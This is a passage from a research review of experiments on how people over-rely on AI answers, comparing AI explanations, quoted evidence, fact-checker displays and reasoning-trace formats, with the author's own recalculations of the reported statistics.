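| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Here the language model's explanations improved both overall accuracy and error recovery. Accuracy was 72.5% with explanations, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI alone. Error recovery was 47.5% with explanations and 27.5% without them. The paper reports identical test statistics for the two measures, so at least one set may be a copying error. A simple comparison of the error recovery rates gives a p-value of about 0.008 if each judgment is treated as independent. That is reasonably strong evidence, but it probably overstates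 the certainty because the judgments came from 20 people who made four each.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped with these questions because a written explanation fits a written problem, whereas with a visual puzzle the reader has to translate words back into shapes. Explanations may also have helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the question and find the one that doesn't follow. A reader can't spot a false statement about Joe Torre's place in a ranking without looking it up. Explanations also reduced over-reliance in experiments with mazes, where they could make the AI's route easier to check.

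This doesn't explain why Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people worse at catching errors on LSAT questions. Their arguments for wrong answers may have been harder to fault, because a person had written each one to be a logical case for its answer, while ChatGPT-5's explanations of its own mistakes may have contained more visible gaps. Cohen and colleagues' participants, who were university students in science and engineering, may also have been better at following an argument than the crowd workers Bansal and colleagues recruited. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with the same questions and both kinds of explanation.

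### Why people accept wrong explanations

One likely reason is that readers take fluent writing as a sign of competence, although language models write fluently whether or not they are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well Theta had justified its answers. When an explanation came without sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Participants in Si and colleagues' experiment often wrote that an explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

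Explanations can also discourage people from checking further. When Theta gave a wrong answer with neither an explanation nor sources, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. People's average confidence in their own answer rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale when they had an explanation. They also opened sources slightly less often, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

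In these results, explanations made people less eager to ask more questions, even when the answer was wrong and asking might have exposed the mistake. The results don't prove that satisfied readers would have caught more errors if they had kept looking.

The paper on the used-car experiment adds that an explanation of how the AI reached its advice may contain no new evidence about the car. A reader can therefore understand the AI's reasoning perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the price is fair. The paper cites earlier research in which people who could see how a model worked were less likely to notice its large errors, perhaps because they concentrated on the model instead of the case.

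People may also feel less responsible for a decision when the AI seems to have reasoned it through. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this idea in *Unveiling the hidden layer* with 200 people who judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000. The AI was right half the time. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car, such as its age, had affected the AI's estimate. Afterwards, everyone rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

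People who felt they understood the AI also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible. Both ratings were associated with more harmful switches, in which a person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the study's statistical model, feeling that one understood the AI was also directly linked to fewer harmful switches (−0.26), which suggests that understanding can help people resist bad advice. But the indirect links through trust in the AI's competence (0.21) and through shifting responsibility to it (0.22) together outweighed that benefit, leaving a small overall association with more harmful switches (0.17).

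This evidence is limited because the researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who felt that they understood the AI. Seeing an explanation had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switches, which could be chance in a group of 200. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so some may have rated the AI as responsible because they had repeatedly followed it. Shifted responsibility is a plausible explanation for over-reliance, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

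### Wrong explanations for right answers

A language model can also give a right answer for a wrong reason. Accepting such an answer counts as a success in measures of over-reliance, but the person may learn something false from the explanation. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with 160 people who learned to recognise Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture.

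Participants first classified six buildings by style alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. At the end, they described each style in their own words. All the AI's classifications were right, but in one group the explanations described features of a different style. The researchers chose features that were visible in the picture, so participants couldn't dismiss the explanation just by looking at the building, but could open a short description of the three styles to check it.

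| Help in the middle stage | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Wrong explanations most clearly harmed people's written descriptions of the styles, which scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). A language model graded the descriptions, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of two people. While they had the AI's help, people given wrong explanations were also less accurate than people given correct ones (p = 0.021). Because all the AI's answers were right, some people given wrong explanations must have rejected a right answer, possibly because the explanation didn't fit what they knew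 about the style.

The effect on later performance is less certain. People who had read wrong explanations then classified 63.3% of buildings correctly on their own, compared with 72.5% for those who had read correct ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.085). Accuracy in the wrong-explanation group fell sharply once the AI's help ended, as Spitzer and colleagues emphasise, but it fell almost as much for people who had seen only the AI's answers. Most of the drop therefore probably came from losing access to an AI that was always right. People who read wrong explanations still learned to recognise the buildings, but they came away with a poorer account of what distinguishes the styles.

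## Is it better to show evidence than the AI's argument?

Showing evidence is usually safer than showing the AI's argument. In experiments at Google DeepMind and at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, people caught far more of an AI's mistakes when they saw quotations or passages from the sources than when they saw an AI's reasons and conclusion. In a third experiment, led by the University of Copenhagen, all participants could open the evidence with one click, and adding an explanation made no clear difference.

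### Ten versions of one fact-checker

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output help people judge whether a sentence is accurate. Developers use human ratings to train and evaluate AI systems, and the researchers wanted to know how an AI could improve those ratings. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Three trained raters had checked each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority view as the correct label.

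The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, explained whether each claim was accurate and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that ended in that verdict.

The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while people working without it were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right about only 60.5%, and the majority view of several people was right about 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed letting the AI decide when it was confident and giving people the rest. This created a design problem because the AI had to help people with the sentences it judged less accurately than they did.

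The researchers ran ten groups, with about 72 people in each. One group worked without AI help. Eight saw different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score, and the last saw a debate. Everyone could also search the web, and the displays carried several warnings that the AI's output could be misleading. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

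| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. The AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences and wrong about 39.5%, so:

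(69.8 − 0.605 × 86) ÷ 0.395 ≈ 45

The same weights reproduce the overall accuracy in the other two rows, which suggests that the estimate is close.

For people who saw the AI's verdict, accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong is the share of its errors they caught. The other two groups did not know what the AI had concluded, so their accuracy shows how well people judged the same sentences without seeing a wrong verdict.

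Quotations helped on the sentences that the AI got right (p = 0.009) and did no measurable harm on the ones it got wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI sometimes found sound quotations but drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a reader could still draw the right one. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the same kind of quotations did about seven points better than the quotation group where the AI was right, but about 19 points worse where it was wrong.

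It is harder to tell which addition lowered accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong. People who saw only the verdict scored lower on these sentences than people working alone, as did people who saw reasoning without a verdict, but neither difference was significant. A verdict with a confidence score reduced accuracy significantly (p = 0.042), and a verdict with reasoning and quotations reduced it most (p < 0.001). People may find a bare verdict easier to disregard than one that comes with support.

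Search results without selected quotations had no measurable effect, even though people who saw them spent the longest on each sentence. So the AI seems to have helped by picking out the one or two sentences on a web page that mattered.

The debate group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This avoided over-reliance but also removed the benefit of the AI's right answers. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from that of people working alone. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the display had twice as much text as the next longest one, so many people may have ignored it.

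### Would the full display win with a better AI?

Quotations gave higher overall accuracy than the full display partly because the AI was wrong so often on these sentences. Suppose people's accuracy in each column of the table stayed the same while r, the share of sentences that the AI gets right, went up. The two displays would give the same overall accuracy when:

79.3 × r + 64 × (1 − r) = 86 × r + 45 × (1 − r)

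This gives r ≈ 0.74. If the AI is right more often than that, the full display would produce higher average accuracy, even though people would miss 55% of the AI's mistakes with it instead of 36%. Most AI products are right more than 74% of the time, so a team that compared only average accuracy would probably choose the full display.

The calculation is rough, because people's accuracy would not stay exactly the same on easier sentences. But Jain and colleagues found that when the AI was more confident, some of the other displays did better than quotations.

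### How firm is the benefit of quotations?

The harm from the full display is better established than the benefit of the quotations. The overall gain from quotations (67.3% to 73.3%) had a p-value of 0.023. That would be reasonable evidence from a single test, but the researchers compared nine displays with the group working alone, and the usual correction for that many comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.006.

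Jain and colleagues also ran versions of the experiment in which people received a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. With this bonus, people who saw quotations were right 72.4% of the time and people without help 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.348). On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%. But even with the bonus, people who saw the reasoning and verdict did much worse on these sentences than people working alone (p < 0.001).

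In a later wave, with four groups averaging 471 people each, quotations no longer helped. Many of these people had practised on earlier rounds or on similar tasks for other teams. Without help, they judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% in the earlier experiment. People who had become good at searching may have found the same quotations themselves, although the researchers didn't test this. The full display, which included the AI's argument and a confidence score, now lowered overall accuracy from 74.1% without help to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

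The practice effect also weakens the paper's best-known figure. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority of people with quotations decided the rest, 91.3% of labels were correct, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the same arrangement with unassisted people. Few experiments achieve such complementary performance. But the researchers collected the ratings made with quotations later than the unassisted ones, from a pool that included people who had already done the task. In the practised wave, where both groups rated in the same period, the arrangement reached 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without. Dividing the work between people and the AI therefore improved accuracy in both waves, but the extra gain from quotations may have come largely from practice.

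### When an explanation replaces the source

The study by Irons and colleagues described earlier compared people who read full articles with people who read automatically selected paragraphs. A third group read a language model's explanation instead. The 162 participants, 54 per group, each judged 15 details from three articles, such as where a study took place, what technology it used and what it found.

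One article was about the capercaillie, a large grouse that lives in Scotland. The correct answer about its main finding was that feeding the bird's predators had cut nest losses from 53% to 22% and increased the number of chicks. The wrong answer was that feeding them had raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%. Both sound plausible to someone who hasn't read the article. The researchers had asked the AI to make up the wrong answers because its real ones had all been correct.

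| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

Explanations look attractive on most of these measures. People worked fastest with them and reported a low workload, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). However, people accepted 86.5% of the AI's answers (last row) when only 70% were right, so they must have accepted many wrong ones.

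The error-catch rate follows from the two percentages in each column. Call the share of right answers that people accepted a, and the error-catch rate c. Then:

overall accuracy = 0.7 × a + 0.3 × c

share accepted = 0.7 × a + 0.3 × (1 − c)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes a:

overall accuracy − share accepted = 0.3 × (2c − 1)

c = ½ × [1 + (overall accuracy − share accepted) ÷ 0.3]

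For explanations, this is ½ × [1 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.3], or about 41%. The same formula gives about 74% for the full article and 81% for the three paragraphs. Putting c back into the first line shows that people with explanations accepted about 98% of the right answers, but also most of the wrong ones.

These rates are approximate, because 30% was the average share of wrong answers across participants. But they fit the paper's chart and its tests of accuracy on the wrong answers, in which the explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.78 below the group with paragraphs. Dividing the derived gaps of 33 and 40 points by those numbers gives standard deviations of 28 and 23 points, about what one would expect when each person judges only four or five wrong answers.

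People shown explanations reported no more trust in them than other people reported in the articles or paragraphs they were shown. But they did report more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people shown the full article and 4.3 for people shown paragraphs. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who noticed they were accepting most answers may have concluded that the AI was accurate.

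Several features of the experiment probably made explanations look worse than they need to be. The researchers told the explaining model to justify the answer, whether it was right or wrong, but told participants that another AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Participants therefore had reason to treat a one-sided case as an independent check. They also couldn't open the article, so they could judge the explanation only by how plausible it seemed to them. A model that actually checked the answer might have exposed many of the errors.

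However, the model sometimes went against its instructions and explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers left those explanations in. Those explanations may have given away some of the 41% of errors that people caught, and a model that always followed its instructions might have misled people more often. The researchers also excluded responses from people who had barely opened the material. Outside an experiment, most people don't open the sources under a chatbot's answer, so passages would probably help less than they did here.

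### When the evidence is one click away

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), participants could always check the AI's explanation against its evidence. The researchers gave 208 people eight claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each claim came with an AI's prediction of whether it was true or false and the AI's stated certainty. Half of the predictions were wrong. Participants could click buttons on the same screen to reveal the two short extracts from web sources that the AI had used.

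The groups differed only in the explanation they saw. One saw reasons for the AI's verdict, one saw reasons for its level of certainty, and one saw a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty. The first two kinds of explanation referred to particular parts of the extracts. For example, the AI predicted that it was false that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The explanation of this verdict pointed to an extract which says that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

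| Explanation | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | People who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used wrong predictions could easily have arisen by chance. Sun, a co-author whose thesis includes a later version of the study, reports a p-value of 0.307. Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence, but this had no measurable effect on how many errors they accepted. The explanations quoted or summarised the extracts, so many readers may have seen enough of the evidence without opening both.

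This is limited support for explanations, because each group made only about 276 judgments of wrong predictions. If those judgments were independent, the four-point difference between reasons for the verdict and no explanation would be compatible with anything from a four-point fall in over-reliance to a 12-point rise. That range includes the seven-point rise that explanations caused in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. So the two experiments don't contradict each other, and explanations may have increased over-reliance here by an amount the study was too small to detect.

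The answer options also made it easy to be cautious. People could either use the AI's prediction or "do more research", and someone who chose to do more research might not have noticed any error. People also declined to use more than a quarter of the correct predictions. Warren and colleagues had first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. In a trial run, people often just read the extracts and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question and allowed five minutes per claim. Some people apparently don't need the AI's opinion when the evidence is short and easy to reach.

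Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information. According to Sun, they went along with the AI 50% of the time when they used the evidence, compared with 64% when they didn't. That gap doesn't prove that reading the evidence made people more critical, because they chose when to use it, and some must have doubted the AI beforehand. People who trusted the AI less tended to use the evidence more, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

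### Why the results differ

The three experiments compared different things, and that accounts for much of the disagreement between them.

| Experiment | What changed | Errors caught without the AI's argument | Errors caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | An explanation replaced the passages | 81% | 41% |
| Jain and colleagues | Reasoning and a verdict joined the quotations | 64% | about 45% |
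| Warren and colleagues | Reasons joined a verdict, with evidence one click away | 64% | 61% |

The tasks and participants differed, so percentages can't be compared directly across rows, but the gaps within rows form a sensible pattern. The loss was largest where the argument replaced the evidence, and smaller where people kept the quotations but also learned the AI's conclusion. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, everyone knew the AI's verdict and could open the evidence, so the only new information was the AI's reasons. Any harm from seeing a wrong verdict would have affected all three groups equally.

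Giving people access to evidence isn't enough to ensure that they catch the AI's errors. In Si and colleagues' experiment, adding ten Wikipedia paragraphs to an explanation didn't reliably help people catch errors. DeepMind's full display also included the quotations, along with reasoning that cited them by number, but people who saw it still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Layout and length may matter. In DeepMind's display, the reasoning and verdict came before the quotations, so a reader who found the argument convincing could stop there. Ten paragraphs are a lot to read for a single claim. Warren and colleagues used two short extracts, with explanations of which parts to look at. Finding out which of these differences matters would require an experiment that varied the verdict, the reasons and the length of the evidence separately, on the same questions.

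### Finding information and deciding what it means

Irons and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from earlier research on automation. A machine can help people find information, or it can help them decide what to conclude from it. Help with finding information usually improves people's work, but help with deciding adds a risk that people will miss the machine's mistakes, because they pay less attention to the task and know less about the case.

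Selected passages and quotations help people find evidence without reading a whole article or search page but leave the judgment to them, whereas an explanation that argues for an answer helps them decide. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest that evidence without a conclusion makes people think the question through. People who saw quotations spent longer on each sentence than people working alone, which fits this idea, but reading more text would also have slowed them down.

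The distinction also fits research on news. In *Fake News and True News Assessment*, Baiyere, Bauer and colleagues gave people evidence about news claims without labelling the claims true or false. Some groups saw an expert's summary from a fact-checking site, with the site's final rating removed. According to a Smith School of Business account of the research, such evidence raised accuracy by six to seven percentage points. Accuracy rose for both true and false claims, and people revised their judgments even when the claim matched their political leanings. But a fact-checker's summary usually makes its conclusion clear even without the rating, so it partly helps people decide. The summaries also came from experts who had investigated the claims, whereas the explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment came from a model instructed to defend whatever answer it received.

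An argument is harmful when it supports a wrong answer, and an AI's argument nearly always supports the AI's own answer. Evidence carries less of this risk because it can contradict the answer it comes with.

### What passages leave out

Passages can protect people from a bad argument but still lack the information needed to judge the answer. In Irons and colleagues' study, the three groups were about equally accurate on simple details, such as where a study took place. On answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats to an animal or a summary of the main finding, people with the full article were more accurate than people with an explanation (p = 0.02). They were also more accurate than people with three paragraphs, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

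Suppose an answer lists predators, a changing climate and the loss of chicks as threats to the capercaillie, and the article mentions each in a different place. If software picks three paragraphs for the words they share with the answer, they may cover only two of the threats. A reader can't tell whether the AI made up the third or the software missed it. People shown only the selected paragraphs accepted fewer answers that combined information from different parts of the article than people shown the full article. The researchers added the comparison by answer type after planning their main comparisons, so this result needs repeating.

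Evidence that is merely on topic can also mislead people, as unhelpful background did in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. In one experiment, Baiyere and colleagues sorted evidence into helpful, related and irrelevant pieces, and the Smith School of Business reports that the related or irrelevant pieces could make people worse at recognising true claims. Raw search results contain a lot of this material. Asking people to think about truth and lies before they read made search results almost as useful as the experts' summaries, so part of the problem seems to be how people read, not only what they are given.

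### Evidence that an AI has chosen

A system that selects quotations makes some decisions for the reader. In the DeepMind experiment, software checked that every quotation appeared word for word on the web page it came from. That prevents invented quotations, but it doesn't guarantee that the page is reliable or that the next sentence doesn't contradict the quotation. The fact-checker was also trained to look for material on both sides of a claim. A system that looked only for support would produce an argument made of quotations, which readers might find more convincing than one in the AI's own words because every quotation would be genuine.

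The claim about windmills came from a meme that used only part of a real passage. The meme kept the statement that windmills never repay the energy spent on building them. The passage said this only of badly placed windmills, and added that one on a good site could repay the energy within three years. A reader who saw only the first part, quoted accurately, would have good reason to believe a false claim. Warren and colleagues warn that this kind of selective quotation could be highly persuasive, especially when the documents are too long for people to notice what is missing.

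People may also judge evidence by its appearance. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources so that participants' opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results. Participants complained about this and guessed how reliable an extract was from its format, its language and, most often, whether it contained statistics. Some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although unreliable sources can include them too.

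Specialists can make similar mistakes. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, cites a study of experts in knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as a network of links. These experts could trust a language model's wrong answers too much when a helpful-looking diagram came with them. The tool's designers therefore treat the displayed evidence as something for the user to inspect and correct.

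None of the three main experiments tested evidence that an AI had selected to support a wrong answer. Irons and colleagues came closest, because their software searched for paragraphs that matched the wording of the wrong answer. People still caught about 81% of the errors, probably because the articles contained nothing that supported the invented details. On the open web, however, a search for almost any false claim will find pages that repeat it.

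## Do step-by-step reasoning traces help people find the mistake?

People who are looking for a mistake can usually find it in a short reasoning trace with clearly separated steps. But in a 2026 experiment where people decided whether to accept an AI's answers, those who saw the trace accepted as many wrong answers as those who saw only the answer.

### What readers see

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers adopted this method because it makes answers more accurate, and only later began showing the text to users. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of the trace, while DeepSeek makes the full trace available for its R1 model.

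One reason to summarise reasoning traces is that few people want to read them in full. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, call traces verbose and tedious to review. Of their 16 participants, who all used chatbots more than once a week, nine rarely looked at the trace and two never did.

A readable version of a reasoning trace may not be a record of the model's reasoning, though. In the experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), researchers found the full reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro too long to use, so they had a language model turn it into three reasons, written as if they were being worked out at that moment.

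A third option is a plan, as in Plan-and-Solve, where the model lists its steps before carrying them out. Researchers devised this method to get better answers, but it also gives the reader an outline.

### Why a trace may not show how the model reached its answer

Even the full text can mislead readers about what the model did. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

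Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the trace includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence also gives the length of a sprint, and a reader would naturally take it as the source. Deleting it made no difference, perhaps because the length was still in the question, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed what came next.

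Traces may still be useful for checking, because a person can see that a subtraction is wrong without knowing how the model used the result. The models had also solved every problem in the test correctly, so Levy and colleagues didn't measure whether people can find errors.

A false step in a reasoning trace often has no effect on the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a trace depend on each other, found that 79.6% of errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% were connected to a correct answer. The remaining errors, about one in seven, fed into a wrong answer, so a reader who rejects an answer at the first false step may often reject a right one.

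### Does a trace change which answers people accept?

Palod and colleagues gave 125 high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who could follow an argument about the problem but probably couldn't solve it. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. These are the results for three of the five groups:

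| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |

The paper concludes that traces make people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. But its figures for the full trace show an increase only for correct answers, with over-reliance the same as without the trace.

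However, each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Even if those judgments were independent, the true effect of the trace could be anything from a 14-point fall in over-reliance to a 14-point rise. The study therefore can't rule out that traces increase over-reliance, as explanations of finished answers did in larger experiments. The rise in acceptance of right answers is better supported (p ≈ 0.03 by a simple comparison).

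Participants also rated whether the trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and their judgments were right 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. Most of the answers that came with a confusing trace were wrong, so such a trace may be a useful warning. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

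To test the effect of mistakes in the trace itself, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to six factual questions, with short step-by-step reasoning that was either sound or flawed. In their published example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning first places Miami in California, then notes that it is on the Atlantic.

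People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning, so most either missed the flaws or didn't think they mattered. If all the answers were right, as in the Miami example, people were correct to accept them, and the flaws caused some under-reliance. Whether the reasoning ended with a statement of confidence or doubt had at least as large an effect as its quality. People accepted 96% of answers after a statement of confidence and 84% after a statement of doubt.

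It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when people clicked a button. With about 23 people in each of these groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

### Plain steps or a plan?

Suppose a shop has five boxes of 12 candles, sells 18 candles and packs the rest into bags of six. How many bags does it fill? The right answer is seven. The table shows an invented wrong solution, laid out in two ways.

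| Line | Plain trace | Plan, then solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60 candles | Plan: find the total number of candles |
| 2 | 60 − 18 = 48 candles left | Plan: subtract the candles sold |
| 3 | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 bags | Plan: divide the rest by six |
| 4 | | 5 × 12 = 60 |
| 5 | | 60 − 18 = 48 |
| 6 | | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 |

In the plain trace, the mistake is on line 2, where the subtraction should give 42. In the other version, the same mistake is on line 5, after four correct lines. A reader who finds the plan sensible may check the sums less carefully. But if the model had left out the 18 candles sold, the plan would make that easier to see, because it would have no line about subtracting them.

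*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six such formats in a study with 50 participants. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote solutions to 140 problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering, and the researchers kept only the 27 problems it solved correctly in every format. They then inserted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions and checked each altered solution by hand.

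Each participant looked for errors in one problem, which they saw in all six formats in random order. Only some versions contained an error. At the end, participants chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

| Format | False alarms | Errors noticed | Errors located | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 96% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 7.7% | 92% | 95.5% | 22% |
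| Several attempts and a majority vote | 12.5% | 93% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 96% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller questions | 20.8% | 92% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 96% | 52.2% | 14% |

A false alarm means that someone reported an error in a correct solution or couldn't decide whether it had one. The "errors located" column gives the share of people who chose the right step, counting only those who pointed to a particular step in a solution that contained an error.

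People noticed nearly all the errors in every format, even when they saw little more than an answer. They knew they were looking for mistakes, and they could compare six versions of the same problem, so they would probably notice fewer in ordinary use. The formats differed much more in whether people could find the faulty step.

### How much can 50 students show?

The difference in locating errors is the strongest result. With plain text, 21 of the 22 people who pointed to a step chose the right one, compared with 12 of 21 with a plan. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.004, which is slightly above the threshold of about 0.003 under a strict correction for the 15 possible comparisons among the six formats.

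The small number of altered solutions is a bigger concern. The researchers put errors into the factual questions in only two of the formats, with six altered solutions in plain text and six with a plan, so one or two ambiguous errors could have produced much of the gap. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan correctly identified the type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text, which is some sign of ambiguity.

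The false-alarm rates are much less informative. There were two false alarms in 26 judgments with plain text (7.7%) and five in 26 with plans (19.2%). A difference that large would often arise by chance (p of about 0.4). The preference for plans is also slight, with 13 people choosing them and 11 choosing plain text.

Lim and colleagues recruited participants through announcements in the principal investigator's courses. These students may be more used to following worked solutions than most chatbot users, and may try harder for their own instructor. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a plan can make it harder for readers like these to find a wrong calculation or premise. It can't show how a plan affects over-reliance in everyday use, and none of the errors it tested were missing steps, which a plan seems most likely to expose.

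Participants also rated whether they would verify each solution before using it, from 1 ("would definitely verify") to 5 ("would not verify"). The average was 1.84 for a direct answer and between 2.30 and 2.64 for the other formats. Seeing more reasoning seems to have made people less inclined to check, though most still leaned towards checking.

### Diagrams and step-by-step displays

Plain text did worst in a larger experiment that compared four ways to display a trace. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 university students check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of the four formats, and nine of the ten contained an error.

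| Display | Correctly judged right or wrong | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one highlighted step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column is hard to interpret because someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group did. An interactive display could have raised the score just by making people more suspicious. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. Locating the faulty step is a better test, because the solutions had four to seven steps and guessing would rarely succeed. People did this much better with the diagram than with plain text (p < 0.001).

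The paper reports the same overall test statistics for accuracy, error location and time, so at least two of the three sets are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons between formats do differ across these measures, and those for locating errors favour all three interactive displays. The differences in time were not significant.

Plain text may have done better in Lim and colleagues' experiment because they divided it into separate steps, whereas Zhou and colleagues used continuous paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues' interactive displays kept the same reasoning but made it easier to compare with the problem, by adding a summary of the key numbers and giving each quantity its own colour. A plan, by contrast, adds text to read before the calculation begins. Both results are therefore compatible with the idea that readers benefit from short, separate steps they can check against the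 question. But Zhou and colleagues changed several features at once, so we can't tell from their experiment which of them helped.

Pang and colleagues let people edit the reasoning. Their prototype arranges a trace as a tree of topics, pauses to ask the user questions, and then writes an answer from the edited trace. Participants compared it with an editable block of text while thinking about personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well they could make sense of the reasoning at 6.44 with the prototype and 5.19 with the text block, and their confidence in their decision at 6.06 with the prototype and 5.06 with the text block.

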